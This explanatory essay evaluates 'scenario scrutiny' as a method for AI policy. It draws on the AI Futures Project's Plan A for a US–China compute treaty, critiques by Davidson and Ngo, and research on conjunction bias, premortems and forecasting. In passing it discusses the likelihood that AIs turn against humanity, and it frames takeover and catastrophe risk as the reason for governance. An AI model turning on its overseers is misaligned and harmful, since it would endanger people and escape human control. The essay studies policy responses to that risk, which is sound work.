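Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches missiles expects missiles in return. If the US breaks the AI deal and China destroys American data centres in response, China can expect to lose its own, so the threat of retaliation discourages China from enforcing the deal. To stop the US from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and the US would do the same to China. Davidson says that in practice both countries would lose most of their physical economy.

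Enforcing the deal would also leave China weaker relative to the US. In the scenario's 2040, the US has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. The chips that countries keep in cold storage would survive the destruction, and the US has 80% of those while China has 8%. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the US to having a tenth as much.

Scenario scrutiny's question about equilibrium is meant to catch plans like this, which need a government to carry out a threat against its own interests. Kokotajlo replies that the economic loss from destroying compute is supposed to be huge. Countries should do it only to stop something they fear even more, and use tariffs and ordinary diplomacy for other violations. If q is the chance that the other side's project ends in disaster, D is how bad that would be and E is the economic loss, a government should destroy the compute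 when qD > E. But E grows every year as more of the economy comes to depend on AI, so a violation has to be more dangerous each year for the threat to be credible.

Kokotajlo accepts that the threat could fail. He imagines a later president whose AI companies say they now know how to build superintelligence safely. Other countries are only partly convinced, but they are "too chicken" to wreck the world economy, so the US goes ahead. He still thinks this would be better than the current race, because scientists would have had several more years to study the problem and foreign governments would have judged the risk bearable.

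Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the race is without a deal. Davidson points out that if the race is 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up 100-fold can't raise the risk much. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented any intelligence explosion, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist. Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on us under current conditions, so he can accept a lot of added risk from Plan A.

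Davidson suggests starting instead with a ban on new chips and chip factories, while letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if needed, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. Kokotajlo said he would be "very happy" with this version but preferred his own for several reasons. He argued that algorithms can't be uninvented, and that new kinds of AI seem more likely to break alignment techniques than extra copies of existing kinds. The safest designs may also need ten times the compute, which countries could more easily supply if they had kept building chips. Davidson isn't sure which version is safer and is broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

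### The order of events, again

Ngo also thinks the authors are too quick to expect a sharp takeoff. He argued in July that AI had by most measures improved far faster than almost anyone predicted, naming Kokotajlo among the few exceptions. But he found its effects on the world underwhelming, apart from the soaring revenues of AI companies. He said it hadn't made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or decimated white-collar jobs. Kokotajlo strongly disagreed, replying that the revenue of AI companies had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, and that speeding up AI research is itself an effect on the world, probably the most important one.

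Events since then support Kokotajlo's view. Marius Hobbhahn (2026) wrote in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Ngo could still be right that political and military power will shift more slowly than scientific ability.

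Kokotajlo largely accepts another of Ngo's criticisms. Ngo thinks that AI will disrupt politics inside the US and China well before superintelligence, and that fear of this will make both governments cautious. In his view, treating a race as the default makes trust look naive and may help bring one about. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the scenario was "too DC-brained". It assumes that the US won't regulate AI until China does, although many Americans already want heavy regulation whatever other countries do.

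He now wishes the story had the US regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He thinks this is more plausible and a better strategy. China is more likely to take the offer seriously if the US has already made sacrifices at home. The benefits start at once, which matters if there is less time than the scenario assumes. And much of China's progress comes from copying American work, so slowing the US slows China too.

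He said he changed his mind mostly because of feedback from various people. While drafting the plan, the team had found that verification technology had to come before the pause. The co-authors had also discussed starting with domestic regulation and decided against it. That was another mistake about the order of events, but writing the story didn't expose it. The method may have nudged them towards a treaty, since someone who keeps asking whether a rival could gain by racing will naturally look for a deal that binds the rival.

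A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed another gap in the politics. The US government doesn't take over the AI companies outright in any of the branches, although it has legal powers that might allow a takeover and voters might like one. The reader doubted that a government which believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Larsen calls American governance a part of the scenario that the team is "especially uncertain about". He also invited people to write new scenarios, including one that starts with domestic regulation and one that limits compute to address Davidson's objection.

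The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed soon after the July interview. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The team spent most of a week on ideas for doing it at home and came up with four:

- a temporary pause, for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve customers
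- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable
- a rule that companies may only use older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a limit on the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors

The team considers the risk limit the best option if the government can implement it competently. In its example, the limit is an average of 1% existential risk per company per month. With three companies over 18 months, that compounds to a 42% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42). The team acknowledges that this is appallingly high, but in the same example a full-speed race carries a 75% risk, and the US can't go much slower without losing its lead. The team estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the US stopped completely. Domestic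 regulation can therefore come before a deal with China but can't replace it.

The authors call these proposals tentative and less thought-through than *AI 2040*. They modelled how much some of the proposals would slow progress, but they didn't write a scenario in which Congress passes one, the companies look for loopholes and China responds. By their own standard, the plan's new first step still has to pass scenario scrutiny.

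Kokotajlo (2026) presented two of the ideas to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he asked for far more transparency from AI companies and for a cut in the share of their compute they use for AI research, from around half to perhaps 10%. Larsen estimates that a fivefold cut would make an intelligence explosion about 3.5 times slower. Kokotajlo didn't mention China in his five-minute statement.

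## Do detailed scenarios improve judgement or distort it?

Writing out in detail how a policy would unfold can reveal problems that a summary leaves out. But detail also makes a story more convincing. Psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a single event within it, even though the story can't be more likely than the event. None of these studies tested AI policy, so they apply to scenario scrutiny only by analogy.

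### The costs its authors admit

In their post for the AI Futures Project, Turner and Kokotajlo list four costs of using scenarios and suggest how to reduce each one.

Readers can get stuck on specifics. A scenario follows one path, and it would be awkward to write that the US nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell which events the authors are confident about. They also can't tell which events the plan needs to succeed. The suggested remedy is footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, but *AI 2040* has plenty of these and Ngo still couldn't tell whether the fast handover to AIs was a recommendation. A short list of the events the plan needs, with a probability for each, would probably help more.

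Scenarios also take longer to read than a list of principles, so Turner and Kokotajlo advise giving busy policymakers a clear list of the main ideas as well. But someone who reads only the list is again judging an abstract proposal, and has to trust that the authors tested it properly.

False confidence is harder to fix. A writer may feel surer of a plan after making it more concrete, yet still be confused about the parts they glossed over. Turner and Kokotajlo think some of this is unavoidable. They say abstract arguments leave people more confused than scenarios do, but they offer no evidence for this. They also say outside reviewers can find the remaining confusions.

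Proponents of scenario scrutiny think the biggest risk may be anchoring on one story. Even the best guess about the future may be unlikely, and a policy fitted to it may fail in other futures. They recommend writing scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, and choosing policies that would work in many plausible futures.

### Why added detail makes a story feel likelier

Turner and Kokotajlo mention in a footnote that people rate easily imagined events as more likely. The idea comes from *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981), which proposed that people often judge an event's probability by running a kind of simulation in their heads, and that the event seems likely if the simulation reaches it easily.

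Kahneman and Tversky suspected that this makes planners too optimistic. A plan is a series of plausible steps, and it is sensible to expect any one of them to go as planned. Failure can come from many different surprises, each of them improbable, so no single story of failure seems convincing. They also expected people to overrate stories that depend on dramatic events and underrate gradual change, which is a concern for scenarios about intelligence explosions and last-minute treaties. But they presented these biases as hypotheses and said that research was lacking.

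In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman published experiments on a related mistake. In July 1982, they had questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.

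The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. The estimate for both events should not have been higher, because every future with both is also a future with the suspension. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which forecasters put at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when asked about it together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

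Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave two contradictory answers. People usually read scenarios the same way, since a reader of AI 2027 isn't asked to compare the story with the outcome alone. *Burdensome Details*, an essay that applies the result to detailed "future histories", warns that correcting your answer when you compare two versions directly doesn't fix the problem in general.

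Tversky and Kahneman attribute the mistake to the causal link between the invasion and the breakdown in relations. People find it easier to judge how likely a breakdown would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second. In another of their experiments, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's age and another man's heart attack, the proportion fell to 29%.

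This is awkward for scenario scrutiny, which asks the writer to explain why governments and companies don't take tempting opportunities. Every explanation that depends on luck makes the story more convincing and less probable. A government programme is at least something the proposer can recommend, but a harmless accident that frightens both presidents at the right moment is luck. Writers could list the two kinds of addition separately, so that reviewers can see how much luck the plan needs.

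### What twenty likely steps add up to

The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(story) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × … × P(Sₙ given all earlier steps)

If each step has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, a ten-step story has about a 35% chance of coming true (0.9¹⁰) and a twenty-step story about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). For a twenty-step story to have even odds, each step would need a probability of about 97%.

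People are probably bad at noticing when a scenario's many steps make it unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky report, from informal observation, that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its weakest link than on its number of links. Suppose one plan needs twenty things to happen, each 95% likely, and another needs two things, each 70% likely. No single step in the long plan looks doubtful, but the plan has only a 36% chance of working, against 49% for the short one.

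So nobody should read a detailed scenario as a forecast. The policy's chance of working may be higher than 12%, because most of the details may not matter. If the policy needs only five of the twenty steps, the chance that all five happen is 59%, and it may also succeed by routes the scenario doesn't include.

The arithmetic also isn't a direct objection to using a scenario to look for flaws. When the AI Futures Project found that the pause in its scenario came before the technology needed to verify it, the exact course of the story hardly mattered, because the same problem would have appeared in most versions. Extra detail makes a story less likely but creates more places where contradictions can appear. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios could help stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to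 assess probabilities.

The same biases can still cause problems indirectly, because they also affect whoever judges whether the finished scenario is plausible. That person may accept a long chain of comfortable assumptions that they should reject.

### Whether several scenarios cure the problem

People who write several scenarios to avoid anchoring on one can make a different mistake, which is to give the possible outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this in experiments he described in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, which the economist Bryan Caplan summarised for Econlib (2006). Tetlock had experts imagine many scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada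 added up to 158%.

The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were the worst affected when working on their own specialist subject. Foxes are normally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them.

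A team that writes five scenarios can at least check that their probabilities don't add up to more than 100%. If they add up to 158%, dividing each by 1.58 would make them consistent, turning a 40% estimate into about 25%, but the new estimates may still be wrong.

Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper on AI scenarios in security policy, that decision-makers given several scenarios often still anchor on one. They cite an observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise attacks encouraged governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. Ngo has a similar worry about scenarios that treat an AI race as the default.

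Montgomery and Nelson advise writers to depart as little as possible from existing trends and, for example, not to assume that humanity will soon reach the "singularity". AI has since improved so quickly that a writer who followed this advice strictly in 2020 would have left out much of what happened.

A large experiment gives better news about teaching people to use scenarios. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of probability training, or none. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and draw decision trees. It also warned them against overpredicting change and letting probabilities add up to more than 100%. (Tetlock was one of the researchers.)

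Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy by Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Forecasters with scenario training did slightly better than untrained ones, and those with probability training did slightly better still. In the first week of a question, the average score for people working alone was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so the results may not carry over to forecasts about a treaty lasting a decade.

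Probability training taught people to ask how often similar things had happened before, and scenario writers could do the same. A writer whose scenario includes an arms-control treaty that lasts eleven years should know how long such treaties usually last. There are plenty of past treaties to check, though no past intelligence explosions.

### Starting from the failure

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem, an exercise that works backward from an imagined failure. The leader tells a team that its project has failed spectacularly, and each member privately writes down every reason they can think of. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

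*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a team that was preparing software for military planners. One member said nothing during a long kickoff meeting but pointed out in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. In another company's premortem, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Interest in an AI treaty could wane in the same way whenever a new president takes office.

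Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and says that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for it by 30%. This overstates the result. According to *The premortem*, a review of the evidence for the method, people in the study produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were good.

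*The premortem* also covers two later tests. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most among those who had imagined failure. A scenario writer who finds a flaw and fixes it may likewise become more confident in the proposal, whether or not the fix would work.

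In a 2016 experiment, Gallop and Bischoff measured the quality of the risks that 101 experienced programme managers and engineers identified. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

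This is the closest of these studies to what scenario scrutiny is supposed to do, and its result is encouraging. But engineers know a lot about torpedoes, and the panel could compare the teams' answers with what had happened, which nobody can yet do for a superintelligence treaty.

A premortem would work well alongside scenario scrutiny. It makes people look for failures even when the success story seems fine, which suits plans that can fail in many unlikely ways. The failure branches in *AI 2040* do something similar, although the same people wrote both the plan and the branches.

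### Bad plans that pass and good plans that fail

Scenario scrutiny can pass a bad policy if its author chooses favourable assumptions, such as an easily solved alignment problem, and can fail a good one if its author lacks the imagination or knowledge to see how it would work. Nobody has measured how often either error happens, but we can use made-up numbers to illustrate why the error rates matter. Suppose half of all proposals are good.

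| Illustrative case | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass | Chance that a proposal is good if it passes | Chance that it is good if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author works alone | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Critics catch kind assumptions | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Critics reject almost everything | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |

When the author works alone, passing scenario scrutiny raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to only 57%. Good critics make the result much more informative. Overly harsh critics reject so many good proposals that failing is little evidence against a proposal.

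Outside critics therefore mainly help stop bad policies from passing. Hostile role-players also help, because they will look for ways to cheat if cheating could let them win. The AI Futures Project says this is why its tabletop exercises produce scenarios that are roughly in equilibrium. Technical reviewers are still needed to check technical assumptions, such as whether alignment succeeds.

An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky suggests another reason to have different people play different roles. Students read about a drugged teenager whose truck hit and killed a man, then completed the sentence "If only..." as either the teenager's family or the victim's might. Of those answering for the teenager's family, 68% imagined keeping him off the road. Only 28% of those answering for the victim's family mentioned the teenager at all, and most changed something else, such as the victim's route.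 A writer who thinks mainly about what Washington should do may similarly overlook what Beijing could do.

Starting the story from several different situations helps with both errors. It shows whether a policy works only under favourable assumptions, and it gives a policy that fails in one situation a chance to succeed in another. But when a good policy fails because the scenario's writer can't see how to make it work, the main remedy is to have someone who supports the policy or knows the subject well try to repair the story before the policy is rejected. This matters for the rival plans in *AI 2040* because people who preferred Plan A wrote their scenarios.

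### Asking critics to write their own

Kokotajlo has asked critics of AI 2027 to write their own scenarios, and people disagree about whether this is fair. The case for asking is that detailed accounts of the future of AI are scarce and much harder to write than to criticise. A critic who writes one also has to reveal their own assumptions, which others can then challenge.

One objection to asking critics for a whole scenario is that useful criticism doesn't require predicting almost everything about AI and society. Someone who knows that a chip-tracking method won't work should be able to say so without also forecasting the next two elections. If critics expect to be asked for a whole scenario, some may keep quiet, and the test would lose their criticism, which is the safeguard it needs most.

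The objection seems stronger. Davidson and Ngo both found serious problems in Plan A without writing rival scenarios, and the authors took those problems seriously. Plan A's detail did help Davidson, who could do calculations with its figures. It is more reasonable to ask for a scenario from someone proposing a rival plan, because they are asking governments to act on it.

Few proposers have done this. The AI Futures Project blames poor incentives, but the amount of work required must also be part of the reason. *AI 2040* had six authors, and few people with a policy idea have a team like that.

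The day after Plan A's release, Larsen wrote that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan in scenario form in nearly as much depth. He said that other proposals, including the White House's AI action plan, stay abstract so as to be consistent with many futures, which makes their trade-offs hard to judge and may hide contradictions. Larsen co-wrote Plan A, so he has an interest in the comparison. There is also a case for plans that fit many futures, which Turner and Kokotajlo recommend as protection against anchoring. But a plan can be too vague to fail in any future, and writing a scenario for one or two of them would show whether it is.

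Larsen wants to see scenarios for an indefinite halt to frontier AI progress, for a treaty limiting each country's stock of AI chips, and for a "CERN for AI", in which one international project develops the most advanced AI while regulation keeps all others well behind. He is also interested in plans he considers worse than Plan A but that might be easier for governments to carry out. The CERN proposal would be a good one to write up because Turner and Kokotajlo use multinational development as their example of an idea that can turn out to be an applause light.
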